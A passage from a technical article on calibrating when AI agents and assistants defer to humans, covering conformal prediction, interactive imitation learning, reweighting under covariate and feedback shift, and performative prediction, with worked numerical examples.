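The same reasoning applies to two thresholds. If no step in a run has a confidence between 0.84 and 0.95, both thresholds lead to the same decisions and the same run. An operator using 0.84 can count the runs that contain such a step. If they make up 8 percent, no event's probability changes by more than 8 percentage points when λ rises to 0.95, so an error rate held to 5 percent could rise to at most 13 percent. The bound quickly becomes useless as tasks get longer. If each step independently has a 3 percent chance of falling between the thresholds,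 26 percent of ten-step runs and 78 percent of fifty-step runs will contain at least one such step. An operator who knows how likely the agent was to take each action may do better by reweighting old runs, as the next section explains.

### Letting a threshold decide when to ask

DAgger needs an expert to label every situation, which is a lot of work. Later systems ask the expert only when a score crosses a threshold. SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second model to predict whether the learner's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) adds a limit on the learner's uncertainty, measured by how much its proposed actions vary. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) hands control to the expert in unfamiliar or risky situations, and has separate thresholds for giving up control and taking it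 back.

These systems retrain the learner on the help it receives, so what a score means can change along with the situations. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) found that with a fixed limit on uncertainty, a simulated car kept asking for help on a curve it had already mastered but failed to ask when the car in front turned suddenly. The paper's method instead trains a score to be high where the learner's current action differs from the expert's, so that requests decline as the learner improves. Compared with ThriftyDAgger, this method did 40 percent better on both the human effort required for takeovers and the speed of learning.

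An alternative is to use a score that does not depend on the learner. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to monitor the robot and estimate how much of the task is complete. The robot hands over control when progress drops sharply or stalls. At its best settings, this rule distinguished failed runs from successful ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 96 percent on each of four simulated tasks. That test used complete runs without handovers, but the same rule also worked through three rounds of retraining without recalibration, and the robot's success rate rose. However, the rule can only react once a problem is visible, which is too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

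*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask an expert for help. The robot puts an interval around its predicted action, adjusts the width whenever the expert shows the right action, and asks when the interval is wide. In a simulated task of placing a cup, the expert changed the goal partway through the experiment. The share of steps on which the expert intervened rose immediately from about 20 to 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent under EnsembleDAgger. When the experimenters changed the robot's starting position instead, the two methods performed about equally well. In this test, the conformal method had a clear advantage when the right actions changed but not when the situations changed, and a deference threshold causes the second kind of change.

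### Calibrating whole tasks

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to calibrate a robot so that changing the threshold does not invalidate the data. In this method, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model scores all five, and the robot keeps those that score at or above a cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. A lower cut-off keeps more options and leads to more questions, so it corresponds to a larger λ.

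Calibrating on individual steps would not work, because the steps of a task depend on one another and the robot's actions determine which ones come next. Even a correct error rate per step says little about the task. If each of ten steps has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, depending on how much the errors cluster in the same tasks. Whole tasks can still be exchangeable, so KnowNo calibrates on those:

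1. Collect past tasks and record the right option at each step, where every earlier step was also done correctly.
2. Give each task the lowest score that a right option received at any of its steps.
3. Choose the cut-off from these task scores. With 99 tasks and a target of 5 percent, it is the fifth lowest.
4. In a new task, apply this cut-off at every step.

If the right options in a three-step task score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the task's score is 0.4, the lowest of the three. This score is above the cut-off exactly when all three right options are, so the robot can check one step at a time without knowing what comes later. The guarantee covers the whole task, and α is now the share of tasks that go wrong.

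The calibration tasks contain only situations that follow from correct actions, but a robot in use might reach others. Correct answers from the helper reduce this risk. If the right option is the only one left, the robot takes it, and if it is one of several, the helper picks it. Either way, the next situation is one that the calibration tasks represent. If the right option is missing, the robot may reach situations they don't represent, but that task already counts as a failure. Whatever the cut-off, the situations up to the first failure come from the same distribution.

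In the contract example, the error rate at step ten is 2 percent in fully checked runs and 5 percent in unaided runs. The checked runs can still be used to calculate the share of unaided tasks with at least one error, 1 − 0.98¹⁰ or 18.3 percent, because that share depends only on what happens before the first error. They can't be used to estimate how much damage follows it.

Helpers make mistakes, and the guarantee does not allow for them. Suppose a robot asks for help on 58 percent of the steps in three-step tasks, or 1.74 times per task. If the helper gets 5 percent of the answers wrong, the task failure rate could rise by up to 8.7 percentage points. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that inattentive helpers could do much worse. When several options are acceptable, the proof also requires the helper to pick the one with the highest score, because another choice could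 lead to situations outside the calibration data.

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that sorted toy food for a simulated person whose preferences were only partly stated. The target was success on 75 percent of tasks.

| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help | Tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
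| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Simple Set, the comparison method, adds options in order of score until their total score passes a limit. The experimenters had to tune that limit in simulation to match KnowNo's success rate. KnowNo met its target for plans, and its guarantee does not cover failures of the arm. With 50 trials per method, the standard error of the 76 percent figure is about 6 points, so the trials are consistent with the guarantee but do not test it precisely. The robot also needed help in nearly every task.

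The method still assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, including the surroundings, the instructions and what people want. Sequence-level calibration accounts for the threshold's effect within a task, but not for people sending different tasks in response. Suppose reliable help leads the telephone company's staff to trust the assistant with twenty-step jobs instead of ten-step ones. Even if each step is as easy as before, the share of unaided tasks with at least one error rises from 18 to 33 percent, so a cut-off based on the ten-step tasks would be too permissive.

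### Language-model agents

The contract example assumes that agents make more errors once they are off course. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly for language models. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring did not penalise them for starting from a wrong total. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a clean history but still got worse with a faulty one.

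Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Agents that reason may therefore be less affected by seeing their own mistakes, but reasoning does not undo a mistake's effects on the outside world, such as a deleted file or an email sent to the wrong person.

Agents that write software also drift from the situations in expert data. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured this drift and found that it grew as a run went on. It proposes letting the student model begin a task and having an expert model finish it, which produces examples of recovery. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) instead mixes turns by the student and a teacher, much as the expert took some of Mario's turns, and reports consistent gains for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

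Errors that cluster in this way also make a run's success hard to predict from step-by-step figures. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that the correct calculation multiplies the chances that each step succeeds given that all earlier ones did. For the contract move this is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 percent. Multiplying the average success rates at each step of unaided runs gives 69.7 percent, because those averages include steps taken after a run had already gone off course. Lin and colleagues found the same kind of underestimate for both models they tested on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

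In their experiments with runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. A threshold on such confidence may not trigger more questions when an agent goes off course, which is when it most needs to ask. In that case, the middle column of the first table is too optimistic. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from simulations of a model that hands over to a stronger one when its estimated chance of success is too low. The method worked only when these estimates were calibrated.

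An agent may also have to make some progress before it can know that it needs help. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding agents tasks in which information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and the agents can discover these problems only by exploring. The frontier models tested achieved only a fraction of their performance with complete information when they had to decide whether to ask. Some never noticed the gap, while others noticed they were uncertain and still went wrong. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions also helped it complete more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on.

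One response is to adjust the agent and its threshold together, since both affect which situations the agent reaches next. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains the agent to keep costs down while a conformal rule moves the threshold towards a chosen reliability. Another response is to change only what prompts the agent to ask. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents could ask a human to remove an obstacle they could not fix themselves. One group also received reminders of the evidence that they were stuck, while the model, instructions and tools stayed the same. Among models that otherwise seldom asked for help, the reminders made requests more useful and increased the number of completed repairs. After an accepted request, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued with its earlier work intact, so asking let it reach steps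 the obstacle had blocked. A human helper might take longer, or fix the obstacle in a way that leaves the agent in a different situation.

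## Can old calibration data be reweighted to fit the new inputs?

An operator can often reuse old calibration data by giving some cases more weight, so that the data resemble the new inputs. This restores the calibration guarantee if the operator knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, as long as the old data include every kind of new input and the right answers depend on the inputs in the same way as before. An agent can calculate how its own choices change the situations it reaches, but not how people will change the tasks they send. The operator can learn that only from inputs that arrive under the new threshold.

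### Weighting past cases

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and right answer alone. Disputes may become more common, for example, while the right answer to each dispute stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to this situation. Each case gets a weight:

w(x) = probability of input x now ÷ probability of input x in the old data.

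Suppose half of the telephone company's questions used to be disputes, and now two-thirds are. Disputes are now 4/3 as likely as before, and routine questions are 2/3 as likely. Only the relative size of the weights matters, so a past dispute counts twice as much as a past routine question. The company has five past cases, which support only a loose guarantee, so it accepts errors on 35 percent of questions. As before, a case's score is the assistant's confidence if its draft was wrong and 0 if the draft was right.

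| Case | Score | Share without weights | Share if the new question is a dispute | Share if the new question is routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New question | Unknown | 16.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Dispute | 0.90 | 16.7% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Routine | 0.80 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| Dispute | 0.70 | 16.7% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Routine | 0 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| Routine | 0 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 12.5% |

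The new question's score is unknown, so the method treats it as the highest. The operator adds up shares, starting from the highest score, while the total stays at or below 35 percent, then sets λ to the next score. Without weights, the shares of the top two scores add up to 33.3 percent and λ is 0.80. With weights, they add up to 44.4 percent if the new question is a dispute and 37.5 percent if it is routine. Both totals exceed 35 percent, so λ rises to 0.90.

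Each case's share is the probability that it is the new one, if we see all six cases without knowing which is new. If the inputs had not changed, all six would be equally likely to be the new case. Because disputes have become more common, each dispute is now twice as likely to be the new case as each routine question. The chance that the new case's score lies above λ is therefore at most 35 percent, just as in the unweighted argument.

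Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for intervals that contained the true value 90 percent of the time. When they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2 percent of the time and weighted intervals 90.8 percent.

That test used the exact weights, which an operator seldom has. But the operator can estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). In the same experiment, weights from two types of classifier each gave average coverage of 91.0 percent. This method doesn't need correct answers for the new inputs, so the telephone company could compute weights soon after a change, before staff have checked any new replies.

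### How much information the weights leave

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative, because a few cases dominate the result. A common estimate of its effective size is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

If the share of disputes rises from 20 to 60 percent, each past dispute gets a weight of 3 and each past routine question a weight of 0.5. If 20 of 99 old questions are disputes, this weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 50. For a target error rate of 5 percent, the standard deviation of the long-run error rate then rises from about 2.2 to 3 percentage points. Tibshirani and colleagues found that coverage varied more between trials with exact weights than without a shift, and that the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

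A few very large weights may reduce the value of old calibration data less than earlier bounds implied. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a group that makes up 0.05 percent of the old inputs and 1 percent of the new ones. Its members have a weight of about 21, and earlier bounds treated the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proved that, apart from smaller terms, the reduction depends on the average weight among the α share of new inputs with the largest weights. At α = 5 percent this average is 5.2, because the group makes up only a fifth of that share, so 10,000 old cases count as about 1,900 instead of 480. Unlike the basic guarantee, Pournaderi's bounds apply to the particular calibration set an operator has.

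### When the calibration data affect the new inputs

The proof for weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new input is independent of the calibration cases. A deference threshold violates this assumption, because the operator calculates λ from those cases and λ affects what people send. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift. It has three steps:

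1. The operator collects independent cases from one distribution, each with its right answer.
2. These particular cases give rise to a new distribution of inputs.
3. The next input comes from that new distribution, and its right answer depends on it in the same way as before.

Fannjiang and colleagues focused mainly on protein design, where step 2 is training a model on measured proteins and using it to propose new ones. For a deferring assistant, step 2 is calibrating the threshold and letting customers respond.

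The five-case example shows why ordinary weights no longer work. Unweighted calibration gives λ = 0.80, and customers respond to that threshold. Suppose the next question gets a correct draft, so its score is 0. In the conformal argument, each old case's weight reflects how likely it is that the case had been the new one instead. If the dispute with score 0.90 had changed places with the new question, the calibration scores would have been 0.80, 0.70, 0, 0 and 0. Customers would then have responded to a threshold of 0.70, so the weight for that dispute must use D(0.70), the inputs that arrive at that threshold. If a routine question with score 0 had changed places with the new one, λ would still have been 0.80, so its weight uses D(0.80). Ordinary weights fail because they use D(0.80) for both cases.

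In general, let Sᵢ be the calibration set after case i and the new case change places. The weight of case i is

vᵢ = probability of xᵢ under the inputs that Sᵢ would produce ÷ probability of xᵢ in the old data.

The right answer to the new question is unknown, so the method tries every candidate answer y, computing all the scores and weights as if y were right. It keeps y if the new case's score is no higher than the weighted 1 − α quantile, which is the lowest score at which the cumulative share of the weight reaches 1 − α. The candidates it keeps form the confidence set. Fannjiang and colleagues proved that this set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, for any model and any number of calibration cases. The link between calibration data and new inputs can be arbitrarily complicated, but it must not depend on the order of the cases or produce inputs that were impossible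 before.

The calculation can take a lot of computing time. If a trained model determines the new inputs, the basic method trains a separate model for every combination of a case and a candidate answer. For some simple models, such as ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), one model per case is enough.

Splitting the data takes less computation. One part is used to determine the new inputs. The other part is then independent of those inputs, so it can be used for calibration with ordinary weights. For example, a telephone company could choose λ on half its cases and check it on the other half. But if λ fails the check and the company uses the result to choose another, the second half has also influenced the inputs. The company would then need fresh data or a method that allows for repeated choices.

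Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on fluorescent proteins, using laboratory measurements of all 8,192 variants. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 variants and designed a protein that the model predicted would be bright. The target was 90 percent coverage. For blue fluorescence, actual coverage stayed close to this, reaching at most 92.4 percent. But when the design procedure strongly favoured high predictions and training data were scarce, many confidence intervals were valid but useless because they spanned the whole range of measured brightness.

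In these experiments, ordinary weights did not produce too many errors, but they tended to make the intervals wider than necessary, especially with little training data or bold designs. With more data, replacing one case changes the model less, so the two sets of weights become similar. Likewise, replacing one of thousands of calibration cases should barely move the deference threshold λ, so ordinary weights should be nearly right if customers respond smoothly to λ. The dependence on calibration data is then a much smaller problem than finding out how customers respond.

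A second experiment used data splitting to design shell proteins for viruses that deliver gene therapy. With 10,000 calibration proteins, coverage was very close to 90 percent at all seven levels of boldness. At the boldest level, more than 17 percent of designed proteins got a confidence set of unlimited size. A system that can defer would hand such cases to a person, so the guarantee still holds under a large shift in inputs, but the system defers more often.

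### Many rounds of feedback

An operator that recalibrates every quarter creates a chain of dependence, since each quarter's inputs depend on all the data so far. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the weights to such chains. Take all the cases, including the new one, and consider every order in which they could have arrived. The weight of a case is

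total probability of the orders in which that case comes last ÷ total probability of all orders.

If all orders are equally likely, this gives the usual equal shares. If only the inputs depend on earlier data, the probabilities of the right answers are the same in every order and cancel out. The operator then only needs to know how likely each input was, given everything that came before it.

The number of orders grows quickly. With 32 initial cases, the exact weights in the fifth round involve 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37 terms, or about 52 million. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the most recent rounds. Using two of them leaves 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

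The approximation worked well in their simulations. In five rounds of protein design starting from 32 proteins, the two-round version maintained its target coverage throughout, whereas the single-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues fell short in rounds two to four. With a neural network and ten rounds, versions that used three or four recent rounds maintained coverage, but their intervals were occasionally infinite, which could be unacceptable in some applications, according to the paper. In active learning, where a model selects the examples to be labelled, the method maintained coverage over 70 rounds and its intervals narrowed as data accumulated.

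In all these simulations, a program chose each input with a probability that the experimenters knew, but we don't know the probability that customers will ask each question.

### Choosing how far behaviour may change

The methods above adjust for a change after someone has decided to make it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use calibration to decide how large the change should be. The method starts with a safe policy, meaning a way of choosing actions whose average loss is already at or below the target. It also needs a new policy that may perform better but that nobody has tested. A cap β limits how much likelier the new policy can make any action. For each action, the method takes the smaller of

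new probability and β × safe probability,

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the safe assistant replies to a certain kind of question 20 percent of the time and defers otherwise, while a retrained assistant would reply 90 percent of the time.

| Cap β | Chance of replying | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
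| 4.5 | 90% | 10% |

At the lowest cap, the assistant behaves like the safe version, and at the highest cap it behaves like the retrained one. The operator knows both sets of probabilities, so it can reweight the safe assistant's records to estimate the loss at any cap before testing that cap on customers.

If the operator does this for every cap and uses the boldest one that appears to meet the target, the choice favours estimates that happen to be too low. Suppose ten bold versions of the assistant all have a true error rate of 6 percent, the target is 5 percent, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Each version has a 31 percent chance of appearing to meet the target. If the estimates are independent, there is a 97.5 percent chance that at least one does, and the operator will then deploy a version that misses the target. In practice the estimates share calibration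 data, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Ordinary conformal risk control also chooses the least cautious threshold that passes, but raising its threshold λ never increases the loss on any case. With its allowance for the unseen case, the method therefore chooses a λ at least as cautious as the one it would choose if the operator knew that case. When the cap changes the agent's behaviour, the average loss can rise and fall as β increases, so this argument no longer holds.

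Conformal Policy Control starts with β at its safest value and raises it in small steps. At each step, it adds up the weighted losses in the calibration data and assumes that the next case will have the largest possible loss and weight. It stops as soon as the total exceeds α and uses the last cap that passed, so it can't accept a bold policy on a lucky estimate after a more cautious one has failed. If the ten bad versions come in order of boldness, the search gets past the first of them only 31 percent of the time, or less often with the allowance for the next case.

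Even this search depends somewhat on chance, so the guarantee includes a correction for stability:

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s.

Here B is the largest possible loss and s measures the average relative change in β if one calibration case were replaced. With α = 5 percent, B = 1 and s = 2 percent, the bound is 6.9 percent. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too much computation to be practical, so the experiments with policies used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

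The paper's three main experiments test different parts of the approach:

- **Medical questions.** The system removed claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers if its confidence in them was below a threshold. The aim was to limit the share of the remaining claims that were false. Like the error rate among tasks acted on, this share can rise as the threshold rises. Searching from safe to bold kept it at or below every target, and the system retained at least as many true claims as it did with existing methods, often many more.
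- **Active learning.** A model chose training examples from three datasets, and some choices violated an artificial constraint. The method kept violations to the target of 20 percent while the model's predictions improved. In some cases, the model became more accurate than one that chose without any limit.
- **Sequence design.** A small language model proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept this share under control, and targets above 60 percent led to slightly better designs than no control at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

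The medical experiment is the closest to a deference threshold, but its calibration and test questions came from the same pool and did not change with the threshold. It therefore tested the search from safe to bold, but not the reweighting. The other two experiments included feedback, but it came entirely from the model's own choices. In the third experiment, the benefit appeared only at error targets far looser than most operators would accept.

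### Agents know their own choices but not their users'

The weight for a situation and the action an agent takes in it has two parts. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, write it as

change in how likely the situation is × change in how likely the action is once the agent is there.

An agent can calculate the second part from its own action probabilities. Within a task, it can also calculate much of the first part, because the situation at step ten depends on its actions in steps one to nine. If the environment responds to each action as it did before, the weight of a whole run is the ratio of new to old action probability at each step, multiplied together across all steps.

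With a hard threshold, these changes can be infinite. If λ rises from 0.84 to 0.95, the agent starts asking for help whenever its confidence is between the two. It always acted in such cases before, so no old run includes what happens after it asks. An operator who expects to change λ can prepare by having the agent choose at random in this range, for example by asking half the time. After the change, a run's weight doubles for each step in this range where the agent asked, and is 0 if the agent ever acted there.

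Randomising helps less as tasks get longer. If each step independently has a 3 percent chance of falling in this range, 100 ten-step runs are equivalent to about 74 after reweighting, but 100 fifty-step runs are equivalent to only about 23. Even so, the reweighted runs are more informative than the bound in the previous section.

People's choice of tasks also changes how likely each situation is, and the agent's action probabilities don't reflect that change. Conformal Policy Control assumes a stationary environment, in which the requests reaching the agent have the same distribution whatever the agent does. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that if requests begin to shift, the operator may have to recalibrate or accept some excess risk.

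In the earlier example, the error rate rose above the target because customers gave up on disputes and left. Weights based on the assistant's own behaviour would not have corrected for this, since they are valid only if the same questions keep coming.

To find the missing part of the weight, the company needs questions that customers send under the new threshold. The randomised trial described earlier would supply them before the full change. A classifier could then compare them with the old questions to provide weights, even before staff had checked any answers. But if staff can quickly check a large enough sample from the trial, the company can calibrate directly on those answers without the old data.

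Either approach describes only the inputs at the threshold used in the trial. If the company tries λ = 0.95, reweights its data and concludes that λ should be 0.90, customers will then respond to 0.90, but the weights were estimated for D(0.95).

### Estimated weights

Calibration with estimated weights is exactly right for the population those weights describe, which differs slightly from the real one. The earlier bound of α + ε therefore applies, with ε now measuring the difference between the two populations. Mittal and Gupta proved a version of this bound and showed that ε is small when the classifier's probabilities are close to the true ones.

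A test of the bound used a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next. The calibration and test data both came from 192 recorded steps, but small movements were common in the calibration data, while large ones, which are harder to predict, were common in the test data. Under the strongest shift, unweighted prediction sets meant to contain the right outcome 90 percent of the time did so only 55.0 percent of the time. Exact weights raised this to 91.0 percent and estimated weights to 90.9 percent, but weighting reduced the effective number of calibration cases from 500 to 73.

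The test was unusually favourable to estimated weights. The experimenters had created the shift using a single number, the size of the movement, and gave the classifier that number. Customers' questions are text, and could shift in topic, phrasing, urgency or other ways. A classifier that fails to detect the relevant difference will give weights close to 1 and leave the error uncorrected.

Limiting large weights can also reduce coverage. The true weights in the robot test went up to about 20. Limiting them to 5 made the effective sample larger, but coverage fell to 83.8 percent because the hardest cases no longer counted enough. An operator who limits weights should lower the target error rate to compensate.

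*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies how estimating the weights affects the coverage an operator gets from a particular calibration set. A 2024 paper by Gazin listed the exact large-sample distribution in this case as an open problem.

### Inputs that the old data do not contain

Reweighting can make rare kinds of cases count more, but it cannot add kinds that are missing from the old data. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the usual assumption that anything possible under the new inputs was also possible under the old ones. This can fail when growing trust leads people to send tasks they never sent before. If customers start asking the billing assistant about inheritance law, no weighting of old billing questions will show how often its answers on that subject are wrong.

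When the weights are accurate, the system defers any question whose share of the total weight, shown in the five-case table, exceeds α, because no threshold is high enough. With 99 old cases and α = 5 percent, this happens to any question that has become more than about five times as likely as before. With 999 old cases, the question must have become more than about 53 times as likely. A question that was impossible before has infinite weight, so the system always defers it.

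Estimated weights may not provide this protection. In the wing-noise experiment, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that an input was new, which made the input's weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues limited the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical problems. When the old and new samples are the same size, this limits the weight to 99. With enough old cases, a question unlike any of them could then get an ordinary threshold. An operator can avoid this by deferring such questions before applying any weights, until staff have collected correct answers for them.

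### When right answers change too

All the methods so far assume that, for a given input, the probability of each answer being right has not changed. This is plausible for proteins, whose brightness does not depend on who designed them. It is less certain for customers' questions, because the company's records may omit something that affects both which customers stay and how hard their questions are.

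Suppose half the disputes the assistant answers are simple and half are complicated, and it gets 10 percent of the simple ones and 50 percent of the complicated ones wrong. The records label both kinds "dispute", so they show only the combined error rate of 30 percent. That rate falls to 10 percent if customers with complicated disputes start calling staff instead, and rises to 50 percent if customers with simple disputes do. Weights based on the label predict 30 percent in both cases. Recording whether each dispute is complicated would solve the problem, but customers may know that before the company does.

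A similar problem arises when the outcome depends on the action. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, studied predictions of what will happen to a given person under a new policy. Say the telephone company wants to predict whether a customer will call again within a week. This may depend on whether the assistant or a member of staff replied. Raising λ then changes the outcome for the same question, even if customers send exactly what they sent before. The weight must depend on the outcome as well as the input:

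w(x, y) = probability of outcome y for input x under the new policy ÷ the same probability under the old policy.

To estimate this, the company needs a model of how each action affects the outcome. Using estimated weights weakens the guarantee by at most half their average absolute error. Calibrating on whether the assistant's draft is correct avoids this particular problem, because the correct bill does not depend on who explains it.

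Other methods add a safety margin for changes they cannot correct. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) reweights for the change in inputs and adds an allowance for any change in how answers depend on inputs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Barber and colleagues that bounds the loss of coverage even when nobody can specify the shift exactly. The bound depends on how much the old and new distributions differ, in correct answers as well as inputs. Staff cannot measure the difference in answers from unlabelled questions, so they still have to check a random sample of new cases, including some that the assistant deferred.

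## What is the right threshold when the threshold changes the inputs?

The right threshold is the lowest one that keeps errors within the target on the inputs the system receives when that threshold is in use. Recalibrating on recent data stops changing the threshold once the data collected under it lead back to the same value. Several thresholds can meet this condition. Some of them cause far more deferral than necessary, and data collected under one do not show how well the others would perform.

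### Stable and optimal predictions

The same problem arises whenever a prediction influences what it predicts. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of such cases. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution. The model is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). It is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each evaluated on the distribution it produces.

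Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. There are two types of coin, X = 1 and X = −1. The forecaster announces a probability of heads of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is then

1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

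If a forecaster has been using θ and refits the model to the resulting data, the new value is μ + εθ. This equals θ only at the stable point, θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast for the first type of coin is 75 percent, and it comes up heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal forecast is 83 percent, although the coin then comes up heads only 77 percent of the time. The exaggerated forecast does better because it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average loss from 0.1875 to 0.1833 despite the error in the forecast. A forecaster who refitted the model at the optimum would move away from it.

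*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes two ways to reduce the risk, learning and steering. Learning means doing better on the current data, which is all that refitting does. Steering means moving the data to where the loss is lower.

### From predictions to thresholds

An operator cannot choose a deference threshold just by minimising errors, because a system that defers everything makes none. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, therefore look for the least cautious threshold that keeps the error rate within α on its own inputs. Let r(a, b) be the error rate over all tasks when a system with threshold b meets the inputs that arrive under threshold a. In the earlier notation, this is R(b, D(a)). Leaving sampling error aside:

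- The recalibration map T(a) gives the lowest b for which r(a, b) ≤ α.
- A threshold λ is stable if T(λ) = λ. It then meets the target on its own inputs.
- The best threshold is the lowest λ for which r(λ, λ) ≤ α.

### An example with three stable thresholds

Consider an artificial system that defers a random share λ of its tasks, so that confidence scores play no part. It makes errors on a share e(λ) of the tasks it acts on:

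e(λ) = 0.10 + k(λ − 0.5), but never below 0.01.

The number k describes how the tasks people send change as the system defers more. If k is negative, the tasks get easier, as when customers stop sending disputes. If k is positive, they get harder, as when users stop giving small jobs to an agent that asks too many questions.

A system with threshold b acts on a share 1 − b of tasks, so r(a, b) = (1 − b) × e(a). With a target of α = 0.05, the recalibration map is

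T(λ) = 1 − 0.05/e(λ), kept between 0 and 1.

If people ignore the threshold, k is 0, so the system gets 10 percent wrong whatever it does and has to defer half its tasks. The value λ = 0.5 is stable for every k because e(0.5) is always 0.10.

When k = 0.3, two thresholds besides λ = 0 are stable. Solving (1 − λ)(0.3λ − 0.05) = 0.05 gives λ = 0.5 and λ = 2/3. At λ = 0, the system gets only 1 percent of tasks wrong and already defers nothing, so recalibration leaves the threshold there. The table shows r(a, b) for all three thresholds.

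| Inputs that arrive under | Error rate with λ = 0 | Error rate with λ = 0.5 | Error rate with λ = 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| λ = 0.5 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| λ = 0.667 | 15.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

An operator at λ = 0.5 has only the data for the middle row. According to that row, ending deferral would double the error rate to 10 percent. But once people had responded to the change, the error rate would be 1 percent, because they would send many more easy tasks. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, ending deferral raises the error rate by 5 points on current data, and steering then lowers it by 9 points.

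The best threshold is therefore 0, where the system handles every task and rarely makes a mistake. At 0.667 it handles a third of its tasks and gets 15 percent of those wrong. Yet all three thresholds are stable, because recalibrating on the data each one produces leaves it unchanged. Checking stability requires only current data, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider it easy to certify. Certifying an optimum is harder because current data don't show how other models would perform after deployment.

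Under an error target, the best threshold is always a stable one, provided that the error rate changes continuously and lowering the threshold λ always adds errors on fixed inputs. If the best threshold were above 0 and kept errors below the target, a slightly lower threshold would also meet the target and would be better. So the best threshold is either 0 or meets the target exactly, and in both cases calibrating on the data collected under it returns the same threshold. The operator is therefore looking for the lowest stable threshold.

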